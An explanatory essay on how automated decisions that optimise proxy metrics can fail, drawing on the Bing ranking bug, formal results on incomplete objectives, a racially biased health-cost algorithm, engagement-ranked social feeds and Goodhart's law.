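# Brittle automated decisions: objectives that miss long-term value or hidden failures

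## What an automated decision optimises, and how it can fail

An automated decision system scores the possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. A search engine orders its results this way, and a company does the same thing more slowly when it releases whichever version of a product does best in a test. The *objective function* is the rule that produces the scores. The *true aim* is what the people responsible want from the decisions, including whatever they cannot measure. The two rarely match, because much of what people want takes a long time to appear or is never measured. Designers therefore build objective functions out of *proxies*, which are measurable quantities used in place of the true aim. The system can fail by choosing an action that raises a proxy but damages the true aim.

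### The Bing ranking bug

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, caused it to show some users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user then rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set share of all searches and revenue per search as two of their top long-term goals. If a team had released every change that raised queries and revenue in a test, it would have released the bug.

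The experiment was an *A/B test*, in which a company gives randomly chosen users a changed product and compares them with users who keep the old one. Because only chance decides who gets which version, a large difference between the groups is very probably an effect of the change. The bad results did cause the extra queries and revenue. People who failed to find an answer searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements because these looked better next to poor links. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, takes more money for a while and then loses its customers to competitors.

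To see which part of the rise was bad news, they split monthly queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. "Queries" here means distinct queries, so the same search repeated within half an hour counts once.

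Better search should bring more users per month, but an A/B test cannot show this, since the experimenters fix the size of each group. Noticeably uneven groups usually point to a bug. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back with new tasks, and queries per session should fall, because a good engine answers on the first attempt.

A fall in that last factor is good only if people completed their task, because they also stop searching when they give up. Bing's analysts have long struggled with this ambiguity. Machmouchi's *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction* describes a user leaving a results page without a click as one of the hardest events to interpret.

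Queries per user is the product of sessions per user and queries per session, so it can hide bad changes in both. If, hypothetically, sessions per user fell by 2% and queries per session rose by 12%, both changes would be bad, but queries per user would rise by almost 10%.

Kohavi and colleagues concluded that Bing should not judge search experiments by distinct queries alone, or by revenue per user without other constraints. They made sessions per user a key component of Bing's "overall evaluation criterion", the experimenters' term for the objective function in a test. They recommended using customer lifetime value to guide the choice of criterion.

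### How slowly the better measure moves

Sessions per user is closer to the true aim than raw queries, but it is slow. The best evidence comes from an experiment that made search worse on purpose. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, enrolled 2.2 million users of a large search engine for 47 days in early 2011 and gave about half of them an older, weaker ranking algorithm. (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a summary of what 26 specialists from online platforms and universities know about long-run effects, identify the engine as Bing.)

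Queries per session rose by over 2% on the first day. Sessions per user, which was expected to fall, rose for the first three days and then fell, but the drop became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. Anyone who read the results on day three would have seen both measures rising and might well have called the weaker algorithm an improvement.

The average also understated the damage, because most searches had the same top three results under either algorithm and many treated users rarely saw the bad rankings. Song and colleagues therefore picked out about 5,000 treated users who first saw clearly worse results after the third week. These users' sessions fell by 5% within days, and by as much as 20% at the worst point.

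A common safeguard is a *guardrail metric*, a measure that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, regardless of its effect on the objective. Kohavi and colleagues in effect propose one when they advise raising revenue only if measures such as sessions per user do not worsen. But a guardrail on sessions per user would not have blocked the weaker algorithm if checked after one week, and Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less.

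A faster measure would have done better here. Song and colleagues counted a query as successful if the user clicked a result and stayed on it for more than 30 seconds, and that success rate dropped as soon as the rankings got worse.

### Pressure and brittleness

The Bing bug showed by accident that worse search results could raise the metrics. A system that tries hard enough to raise its scores can find such changes on its own. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system tries, for example how many options it compares or how long its developers train it. The pressure on commercial objectives is considerable. Sigerson and colleagues put the number of experiments at 10,000 to over 100,000 a year for platforms with more than ten million monthly users. If a few of the changes tested raise revenue by making the product slightly worse, a rule that selects changes by revenue will keep them.

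Training also makes the choice of measure matter more, since a learning algorithm compares far more possible rankings than any team could test on users. Harry Shum, then head of research and development at Bing, introduced Craswell and Radlinski's post *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing*. He wrote that no perfect measure of user satisfaction exists, and that once the learning systems are powerful enough, the choice of substitute strongly influences the results they return.

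Short-term objectives may still lead to the right decision in most cases. The specialists whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together mostly thought that an effect seldom changes sign between the short and the long run, and that published work exaggerates how often signs change because reversals make better stories. In one analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases, though two months is not a very long run.

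The exceptions, though, are concentrated in a few areas. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality or relevance signals, very aggressive money-making in games, and some pricing experiments. A decision system is *brittle* if it performs well by its own measure under familiar conditions but fails sharply when pressure or conditions change. A system that optimises queries and revenue fits this definition because it may rank many ordinary changes correctly but badly misjudge changes to relevance, which search engines make routinely.

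The 2012 paper that reports the Bing bug also states that Microsoft could not find a single experiment in which a statistically significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. This is consistent with the bug, because a metric can mislead without changing direction. In Song and colleagues' experiment, queries per session were up by over 2% on the first day and by about 1% for the first two weeks, and throughout that time the rise meant that people were working harder to find answers. Waiting longer helps if such a metric eventually reverses, but until then a team that counts more queries as success will mistake a worse result for a better one.

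### Missing value and hidden failure

A score can mislead because of what the objective leaves out, or because of how somebody computes it. The two faults need different repairs.

An objective has *missing value* when it omits something people want, often because it arrives after the decision. When Facebook cut its notifications down to the relevant ones, people spent less time on it at first, but after a year they spent more time than the comparison group. A team judging by the early weeks would have dropped a change that later increased time spent.

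In a *hidden failure*, the objective is right, but the model or instrument behind it fails under conditions nobody tested. It took a 21-month randomised experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora to expose one such failure. Methods that estimated the long-run effect of the ads from observational data often missed the true effect and sometimes got its sign wrong. These methods assume that no unrecorded trait, such as how much free time a person has, affects both early and later use.

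A *hidden failure mode* is a type of failure that the objective and the usual tests do not detect. In one mundane example, engineers at Microsoft added code that slowed users down slightly whenever they clicked a search result, and recorded clicks went up. Kohavi and colleagues explain that websites lose some click records when the browser moves on too quickly, and that a longer wait reduces the loss. Recorded clicks can therefore rise even if nobody clicks more.

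Although the Bing bug began as a software error, the fault in the objective was missing value, not hidden failure. Bing's instruments counted queries and revenue correctly, but the objective left out whether people would return. A better forecasting model would not have helped, because a perfect forecast of next week's revenue per user would only have strengthened the case for keeping the bug. Similarly, adding customer loyalty to the objective does not correct the revenue figure if the logs record the same revenue twice.

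### Goodhart's law

The general problem predates web experiments. The economist Charles Goodhart described it in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, reprinted as a book chapter (Goodhart, 1984). The authorities had adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and the paper describes running it as troublesome and at times unhappy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording of his law, which says that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

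The popular form of the law came from critics of audit and accountability. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, stated it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the assessment of British universities, reworded it into the version most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

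The original is narrower and more useful for someone setting an objective. It concerns a relationship between two quantities that holds as long as nobody relies on it to make decisions. Over the years and across the market, a better search engine should attract more queries. That gives a manager a reason to watch query share, but much less reason to choose between two ranking algorithms by counting queries, because a team that does so can raise the count by other means, including making the results worse.

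The popular form also claims too much if taken literally. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test of six search box designs on MSN Real Estate, a Microsoft property site, in which revenue per user was the only objective. The winning design raised revenue by almost 10%. They treat this as a success, and nothing in their account suggests otherwise.

Neither version gives a threshold or a rate. Goodhart seems to have made no great claims for his, which he called "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*. In practice, people need to know how far they can optimise a given proxy before results on the true aim begin to worsen. Optimising past that point is *overoptimisation*, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms that produce it.

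### Why a rising score cannot settle the matter

Suppose, to keep the algebra simple, that the different kinds of value add up. Let $U$ be how well a decision serves the true aim, $V$ the part of that value which the objective leaves out, and $e$ the error of the model or instrument. The score $S$ is then

$$S = U - V + e,$$

and when the decision changes, the score changes by

$$\Delta S = \Delta U - \Delta V + \Delta e.$$

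The experimenter sees only the change in the score, $\Delta S$. It can rise because the decision improved, because the decision gave up some omitted value to gain more of the measured kind, or because the error grew. If the measured part rises by 30 and the omitted part falls by 50, the true aim loses 20 while the score rises by 30. Enrolling more users makes the estimate of $\Delta S$ more precise, but separating it into its parts requires evidence from outside the score.

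Bing also had a valid result that looked much like the bug. Kohavi's *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a later book with the same title as the 2012 paper, describes a test of a new title layout that set off a "revenue-too-high" alert within hours. Such alerts usually point to a serious bug, such as one that records revenue twice or breaks everything on the page except the advertisements. In this test, revenue really had risen by 12%, which was worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Bing's staff repeated the experiment several times over a long period, and the key measures of user experience did not get significantly worse.

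A broken product raised revenue by 30% and a good idea raised it by 12%, and other measures were needed to tell them apart. The alert was still useful, because only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, which makes a very large gain suspicious in itself. But such an alert only catches large jumps. The weaker algorithm in Song and colleagues' experiment raised queries per session by a little over 2% on its first day, which probably would not have triggered one.

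## Listing what the objective leaves out

People can use evidence from outside the score to tell a real gain from a harmful one, but only if they know what evidence to collect. Bing's analysts turned to sessions per user because they already regarded loyal users as part of the true aim. Anyone who sets a new objective has to work out in advance what the true aim includes. In a simple mathematical model, the omissions that matter most are the things a system can sacrifice to raise its score.

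### A model of an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with $L$ attributes that people value, such as a site's revenue or the well-being of its users. True utility, $U$ in the earlier formula, goes up if any attribute goes up while the others stay the same. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$. The remaining "unmentioned" attributes count towards $U$ but not towards the proxy.

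Raising any attribute uses resources, and the total used must stay within a limit. On a website, these resources might be users' attention and space on the page. Each attribute also has a lower bound, the worst level it can reach. The system changes the world bit by bit, by any route, until the proxy is as high as these limits allow.

Theorem 1 is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. If some unmentioned attribute were still above its lower bound, the system could lower it slightly. That would free some resources without changing the score, because the proxy does not depend on that attribute. Spending those resources on an attribute that the proxy does include would raise the score, so the system had not reached the highest score.

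The proof depends on the attributes sharing a resource. If lowering an unmentioned attribute freed none of that resource to raise the score, the system would gain nothing by lowering it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not find this theorem surprising, and they point out that the final state may not be bad. People may care so little about the unmentioned attributes that large gains elsewhere make up for losing them. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the gains cannot make up for the loss.

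The theorem requires that, for every utility level $u$, the set of states that the budget allows and that have utility of at least $u$ be *compact*, which here means bounded and including its own boundary. This set ignores the lower bounds. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, you either run out of resources or end up with utility below $u$.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to a guarantee of harm. The guarantee covers any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes, and any attribute the proxy leaves out. For any utility level $u$, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually bring true utility down to $u$ or below if the lower bound of the omitted attribute is low enough.

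The main step of the proof resembles the first one. By compactness, some state has the highest score among the feasible states with utility of at least $u$. If an attribute the objective leaves out can still fall from there, the system can lower it to get a higher score. No feasible state with utility of at least $u$ has a score that high, so utility must be below $u$ once the system's score exceeds this maximum.

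Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from spending one more unit of resources on it. The condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. This result assumes that utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and that the cost of raising an attribute further never approaches zero.

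### A recommender system, with numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue ($A$), the quality of engagement ($B$), the diversity of content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$). Utility and the limit on resources are

$$U = A + B + C + D, \qquad A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100.$$

The squares mean that each further unit of an attribute takes more resources than the last. Revenue is easy to measure, but community well-being is extremely hard to. The designers choose $A + B$ as the proxy, so in the earlier formula the score is $S = A + B$ and the omitted value is $V = C + D$.

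Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts at $A = B = 4$ and $C = D = 5$. This uses 82 of the 100 units of resources. If the system uses the spare 18 units before it takes anything from $C$ and $D$, and treats the two attributes in each pair alike, it passes through these states:

| Stage | $A$ and $B$, each | $C$ and $D$, each | Score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
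| Start | 4 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| No spare resources left | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Trading begins | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Trading continues | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest possible score | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility reaches 20, the highest value that the budget allows, and then falls to 14.1, while the score goes up at every stage.

Sensitivity explains where the turn comes. In this example, an attribute at level $x$ has a sensitivity of $1/(2x)$, so the four attributes have equal sensitivities when all are at 5. Once $A$ is at 6 and $C$ is at 3.7, a unit of resources adds about 0.08 to utility if used on $A$, but would add about 0.13 if used on $C$. The last trades are the worst, because going from the fourth row to the fifth raises the score by 0.14 and lowers utility by almost 1.9.

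The assumption about spare resources affects only how utility changes before the system reaches its final state. A system that cut diversity on its first day, while resources were still spare, could lower utility immediately. But only one state has the highest score, so utility ends at 14.1 on every route to that state.

The starting point matters more. From $A = B = 1$ and $C = D = 5$, utility rises from 12 to 20 and then falls to 14.1. The system again removes all diversity and well-being. The designers end up almost six points below the best they could have had, but still better off than if they had left the system switched off.

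### When the omission makes things worse than before

This second start illustrates one of two objections that Neth raises to Theorem 2 in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophy paper. The theorem guarantees harm only if an attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough, which may not be possible in practice. In Neth's own example, people value happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, utility is $x + y$, the budget is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither can go below zero. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with a utility of about 4.25, which is worse than starting at $x = y = 3$ (utility 6) but better than starting at $x = y = 2$ (utility 4).

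The lower bound prevents the harm. If beauty could fall to −10, the same system would give up ten more units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness, and would end with a utility of about −5.7.

The second objection is that compactness excludes reasonable ways of measuring utility. Suppose there is a limit to how bad things can get. Then for a low enough $u$, every affordable state has a utility of at least $u$, including states in which some attributes are arbitrarily low. The set of states with utility of at least $u$ is therefore unbounded, so the condition fails. Neth shows that if the utility in the happiness and beauty example is compressed into a bounded range without changing the ranking of states, the condition no longer holds, even though the proxy fails in the same way.

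Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than today.

Together with Theorem 1, Minimal Balance means that fully optimising a proxy cannot lead to the best state. Actual Balance is stronger and means that the final state will be worse than doing nothing.

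Both starts of the recommender system satisfy Minimal Balance, because the best state has diversity and well-being at 5. Checking Actual Balance means setting diversity to zero and finding the highest total utility the other three attributes can give. The maximum comes from dividing resources equally among them, which gives each a level of $\sqrt{100/3}$, or about 5.8, and a total utility of 17.3. The first start meets the condition because its utility of 18 is higher than this, while the second, at 12, does not.

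A proxy can be unsafe even when the condition is not met. From $A = B = 3$ and $C = D = 5$, utility starts at 16, below the 17.3 threshold, and still falls to 14.1. The system removes both diversity and well-being, while the test covers the loss of only one.

Actual Balance is useful in practice because people only need to judge whether one outcome is better than another, without putting a number on utility. A team that has never measured community well-being can still discuss whether any feed that destroyed it would be better than their current one.

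Neth also measures the utility lost by maximising a proxy. The *ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the highest possible utility and the utility at the proxy's maximum, which is 5.9 in the recommender example. Finding out and maximising the true aim is worthwhile if doing so would use up less utility than this. The *actual proxy loss* is the utility at the starting point minus the utility at the proxy's maximum. It is 3.9 for the first starting point and −2.1, a gain, for the second.

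All these results describe what happens after the system has optimised as far as it can. They do not indicate how soon utility will begin to fall, and the model leaves out uncertainty and outside events.

### Drawing up the list

The model can be turned into a procedure for examining an objective before anyone uses it:

1. Name the true aim without mentioning a metric. "Give extra care to the patients who would benefit most" is an aim, while "enrol the patients with the highest predicted costs" is one way of pursuing it.
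2. List who is affected and how. Include people who do not use the product, and effects that will take years to appear. Split groups whose interests may differ.
3. Mark each item according to whether the objective contains it, contains a stand-in for it or omits it.
4. For every item that the objective omits or covers only by a stand-in, ask what the system could gain by giving it up. Find out which resource it shares with the measured items, how low it could fall, and whether any achievable outcome with that item at its worst would still be better than today.

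Whoever asks these questions needs to know how the system could raise its score, since the fourth step depends on it. Here is part of a list for the objective that would have released the Bing bug, queries and revenue per user:

| Who is affected | What they want | Does the objective contain it? | How could the system trade it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People searching | An answer at the first attempt | No, and more queries may mean less of it | Worse results make them search again |
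| Microsoft | Users who return next year | No | Worse results bring in revenue now and drive users away later |
| Advertisers | Clicks from interested customers | Through a stand-in, revenue | Poor links make advertisements look better by comparison |
| Owners of websites | Visits from people who need their pages | No | Advertisements take clicks from ordinary results |

The shared resource is the results page and the user's attention to it. Some entries, such as the visits that websites lose, are plausible guesses. The list is meant to identify what to check, so it should include risks that may turn out to be small.

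The list is also more useful if it states which objective it concerns. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 specialists from online platforms and research institutions. It distinguishes four senses in which a platform can "maximise" something: as the company's overall goal, as a team's goal over six to twelve months, as the criterion for releasing a feature after a test of one or two weeks, or as a term in the formula that ranks each item. A ranking formula might omit whether users return while the release decision still takes it into account. If all four omit it, nothing stops the system from reducing return visits to improve something the objectives do include.

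Once an omission is listed, platforms can begin to measure it by scoring the quality of items, offering controls such as "see less like this", and asking a random sample of users about particular posts. Clicks and controls come disproportionately from a small share of users, a weakness the surveys avoid. But survey answers are sparse, so platforms train models to predict what people would have said. Cunningham and colleagues report that at one platform the predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers. Adding such a prediction to the objective gives the omission some weight, but the prediction is itself a weak proxy.

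Another remedy is a guardrail metric, which in this model means raising an item's lower bound. If the designers of the recommender system kept both diversity and well-being at 4 or above, the first starting point would lead to a utility of 19.7 instead of 14.1. If they protected only diversity, the system would take more from well-being, and utility would end at 17.0, below the 18 where it began. Protecting only the item that is easiest to measure can therefore leave most of the problem in place.

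Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if all the attributes left out of a suitably chosen proxy stay constant, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. Neth replies that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything, and nobody can easily hold constant what they cannot measure. Changing the proxy over time, or stopping when things get worse, is difficult for much the same reason.

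### Health costs in place of health need

A case from American health care shows what listing an objective's omissions can uncover. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the large academic hospital in the study, the algorithm gave every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

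The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

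To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Among patients above the 97th percentile, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year without using race, and it was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost \$35,541 on average and White patients \$34,059. But equally sick patients did not have equal costs. Black patients cost \$1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care and to the way the health system treats Black patients, including lower trust and doctors' biases.

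This is missing value, as at Bing. The algorithm predicted costs accurately, but the objective left out illness that did not lead to spending.

Cost seemed a reasonable choice. Sicker people do cost more on average, part of the programme's purpose was to save money, and the whole industry used cost predictions this way. But the first step of the list would have raised a doubt. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, such programmes do not reduce costs overall, but mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put patients in hospital. Stating the aim as preventing those deteriorations raises the question of who might deteriorate without having run up large bills. The fourth step identifies the trade. Places were limited, so a patient with high costs could take one from a sicker patient with low costs.

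Health cost also differs from the proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which contain some of the things that people value. Cost tends to go with ill health but is not a part of health. Neth calls this a correlated proxy and shows that Theorem 1 still applies to it. For such a proxy, the list needs an extra question about who would get a different value on the proxy despite having the same need. The answer here, that the people with lower costs were disproportionately Black, came from data on health as well as costs and could not have come from the model.

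Obermeyer and colleagues then tested how much the choice of target mattered. They trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, each to predict a different outcome, and compared the patients whom each placed at or above the 97th percentile in the remaining third:

| What the model predicted | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
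|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well at finding people with high costs and people with many conditions, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first and the last. A team that compared the models by overall accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which one to use.

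Doctors corrected very little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is well within chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score groups would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A trial version that combined predictions of health and cost cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. A count of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy for health, because someone who never sees a doctor gets no diagnosis. The new version therefore needs its own list of what the objective leaves out.

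### Engagement in place of what users want

Social media feeds are closer to the recommender system in the model. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten types of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it. Engagement measures something that matters to the company. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed.

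One omission for such a feed is whether people want to see the posts that hold their attention. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension hid each user's page while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

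In the study's 2023 preprint, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Someone who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that engagement was a harmless stand-in for what people want.

The posts the algorithm chose were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users felt worse about those opponents after reading the posts. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep the versions of an algorithm that bring users back. Users did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

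These differences are modest, and they describe immediate reactions to single tweets. Milli and colleagues mention an experiment on Facebook and Instagram's ranking algorithms that found no significant effect on hostility between political groups over up to three months. The participants in Milli and colleagues' own study were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Still, other evidence supports a difference between political and other content. Several participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that the negative relationship between quality and engagement was stronger for political and health content, and in 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on their predicted comments and shares. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' study of 715 American X users, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value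 tensions* (2026), describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for users' stated values.

The obvious fix is to rank tweets by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 for a "yes", 0 for indifference and −1 for a "no", then keeping the top ten of the roughly twenty tweets collected for each user. The new feed contained less anger, partisanship and political hostility than the algorithm's.

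However, the improvement came almost entirely from giving fewer of the top ten places to tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed at about the same level. A society might want a feed to show people political views other than their own, but the users' answers left that out.

When several tweets had the same rating, Milli and colleagues also tried choosing the ones without hostility towards political opponents instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The simulation could only rearrange about twenty tweets per person, around half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might get a different result.

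## Judging how hard an imperfect objective can be pushed

Even after a careful list of omissions, an objective remains incomplete, and people still have to use it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on trading resources covers only optimisation taken to its limit, and moderate optimisation of a flawed proxy often does more good than harm. How hard an objective can be pushed depends on why the score differs from the true aim, and on how large the difference becomes among the highest-scoring options.

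### Four mechanisms of overoptimisation

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, which Garrabrant first set out in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

*Regressional* failure is the mildest kind, and nobody can avoid it. Every imperfect score contains some noise, so picking the highest score favours lucky options as well as good ones. Suppose a shop tests 20 versions of an email and sends the one that got the most clicks. The winner was probably both good and lucky, so its next mailing will probably do less well. The usual sign is a gain that shrinks, but does not disappear, when it is measured again. If this is the only problem, Garrabrant advises choosing the top scorer anyway, because it is still the best bet.

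*Extremal* failure occurs when the search for high scores goes beyond the range in which the link between score and aim was observed. A wind gauge, for example, may read correctly up to its design limit and too low beyond it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of a model that scores written answers. If longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers past the point where length helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimised language models write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

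One sign of extremal failure is that the winning option looks unlike anything in the data. Another is that further optimisation makes results worse, not just less good than predicted. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

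*Causal* failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the aim. Clicks usually go with useful search results, but the Microsoft engineers whose code slowed users down after each click raised the recorded clicks without improving any result. Answer length can fail this way too, because informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. A proxy that fails this way predicts the aim well while people only observe it, but stops predicting it when they deliberately change it. A randomised experiment can reveal this if it also records a separate measure of the aim.

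*Adversarial* failure comes from other people or systems pursuing their own aims. For example, ratings may have been a good guide to quality before a marketplace began ranking sellers by average rating, but the ranking gives sellers a reason to buy reviews. Adversarial failure is the likely cause when a relationship held in old data but weakened after the people affected learned the rule, especially among those with the most to gain.

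The categories overlap. A seller who buys reviews, for example, is also raising a proxy without improving quality. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" may be too broad to be useful, and that regressional failure does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because Goodhart described a regularity that collapses, whereas ordinary noise only weakens one. Someone choosing how hard to optimise mainly needs to know whether a failure would shrink the gain or reverse it.

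### What the best of many options is worth

The formula in the first section wrote the score as true value, minus omitted value, plus error. It is simpler here to combine the last two into a single discrepancy $X$, so that

$$S = U + X.$$

Suppose that $U$ and $X$ are independent across the available options, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average option is then worth 0. Gao and colleagues prove that when both quantities are normal with mean 0, an option with score $s$ has an expected true value of

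$$E[U \mid S = s] = s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(U)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

Here the two variances are equal, so half of any score is real and half is luck.

The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average. The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the highest-scoring of 10 options has an average score of about 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. With 1,000 options, the highest draw averages 3.24, so the top option's score averages 4.58 and its true value averages 2.29.

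The extra 990 options therefore improve the decision, but they also double the amount by which the score overstates the winner's value. A team that budgeted using the score would have picked a good option and still missed its forecast badly. Noisier scores make this worse. If the standard deviation of $X$ is 2 instead of 1, only a fifth of each score is real, and the best of 1,000 options scores 7.25 but is worth 1.45.

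Under these assumptions, comparing more options never lowers the true value of the one selected. This conclusion requires the discrepancy to be independent of true value and very large discrepancies to be extremely rare.

### When rare errors are very large

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. Financial returns are a familiar example. Measurement faults could also be heavy-tailed if most have little effect and a few have an enormous one.

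Heavy tails change the most likely way to reach a high score. If the value $U$ and the discrepancy $X$ are both standard normal, a score of 5 is about 500 times as likely to come from 2.5 of each as from an average option with a discrepancy of 5. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail, a very high score probably comes from one huge error, and a good option is no more likely to have such an error than a bad one.

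*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selecting options by score can achieve nothing in the limit. As the score threshold for selection rises without limit, the average true value of the selected options falls back to the average of the whole population if the discrepancy between score and true value meets three conditions: it is independent of true value, it has a heavy tail of a fairly regular kind, and that tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of true value.

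As a hypothetical example of how this happens, suppose the normal distributions are the same as before, but one option in 1,000 also has a measurement fault that adds at least 10 to its score. The chance that a fault exceeds a larger size $x$ is $(10/x)^2$, so a few faults are huge.

| Options compared | Winner's true value, normal error only | Winner's true value, with rare faults |
|---|---|---|
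| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | about 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | about 0.1 |

A team comparing 10 options would hardly notice the faults, and with 100 options the faults would still do little harm. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one option has a fault, and if one does, a faulty option almost always wins. With 10,000, about ten options are faulty, and the one with the largest fault usually ranks first regardless of its actual value, typically with a score near 40.

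In this example, options that score 4 or 5 are mostly good and options that score 40 are mostly average, so near the top a higher score goes with a lower true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches the same result when the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, and finds only a very weak effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed.

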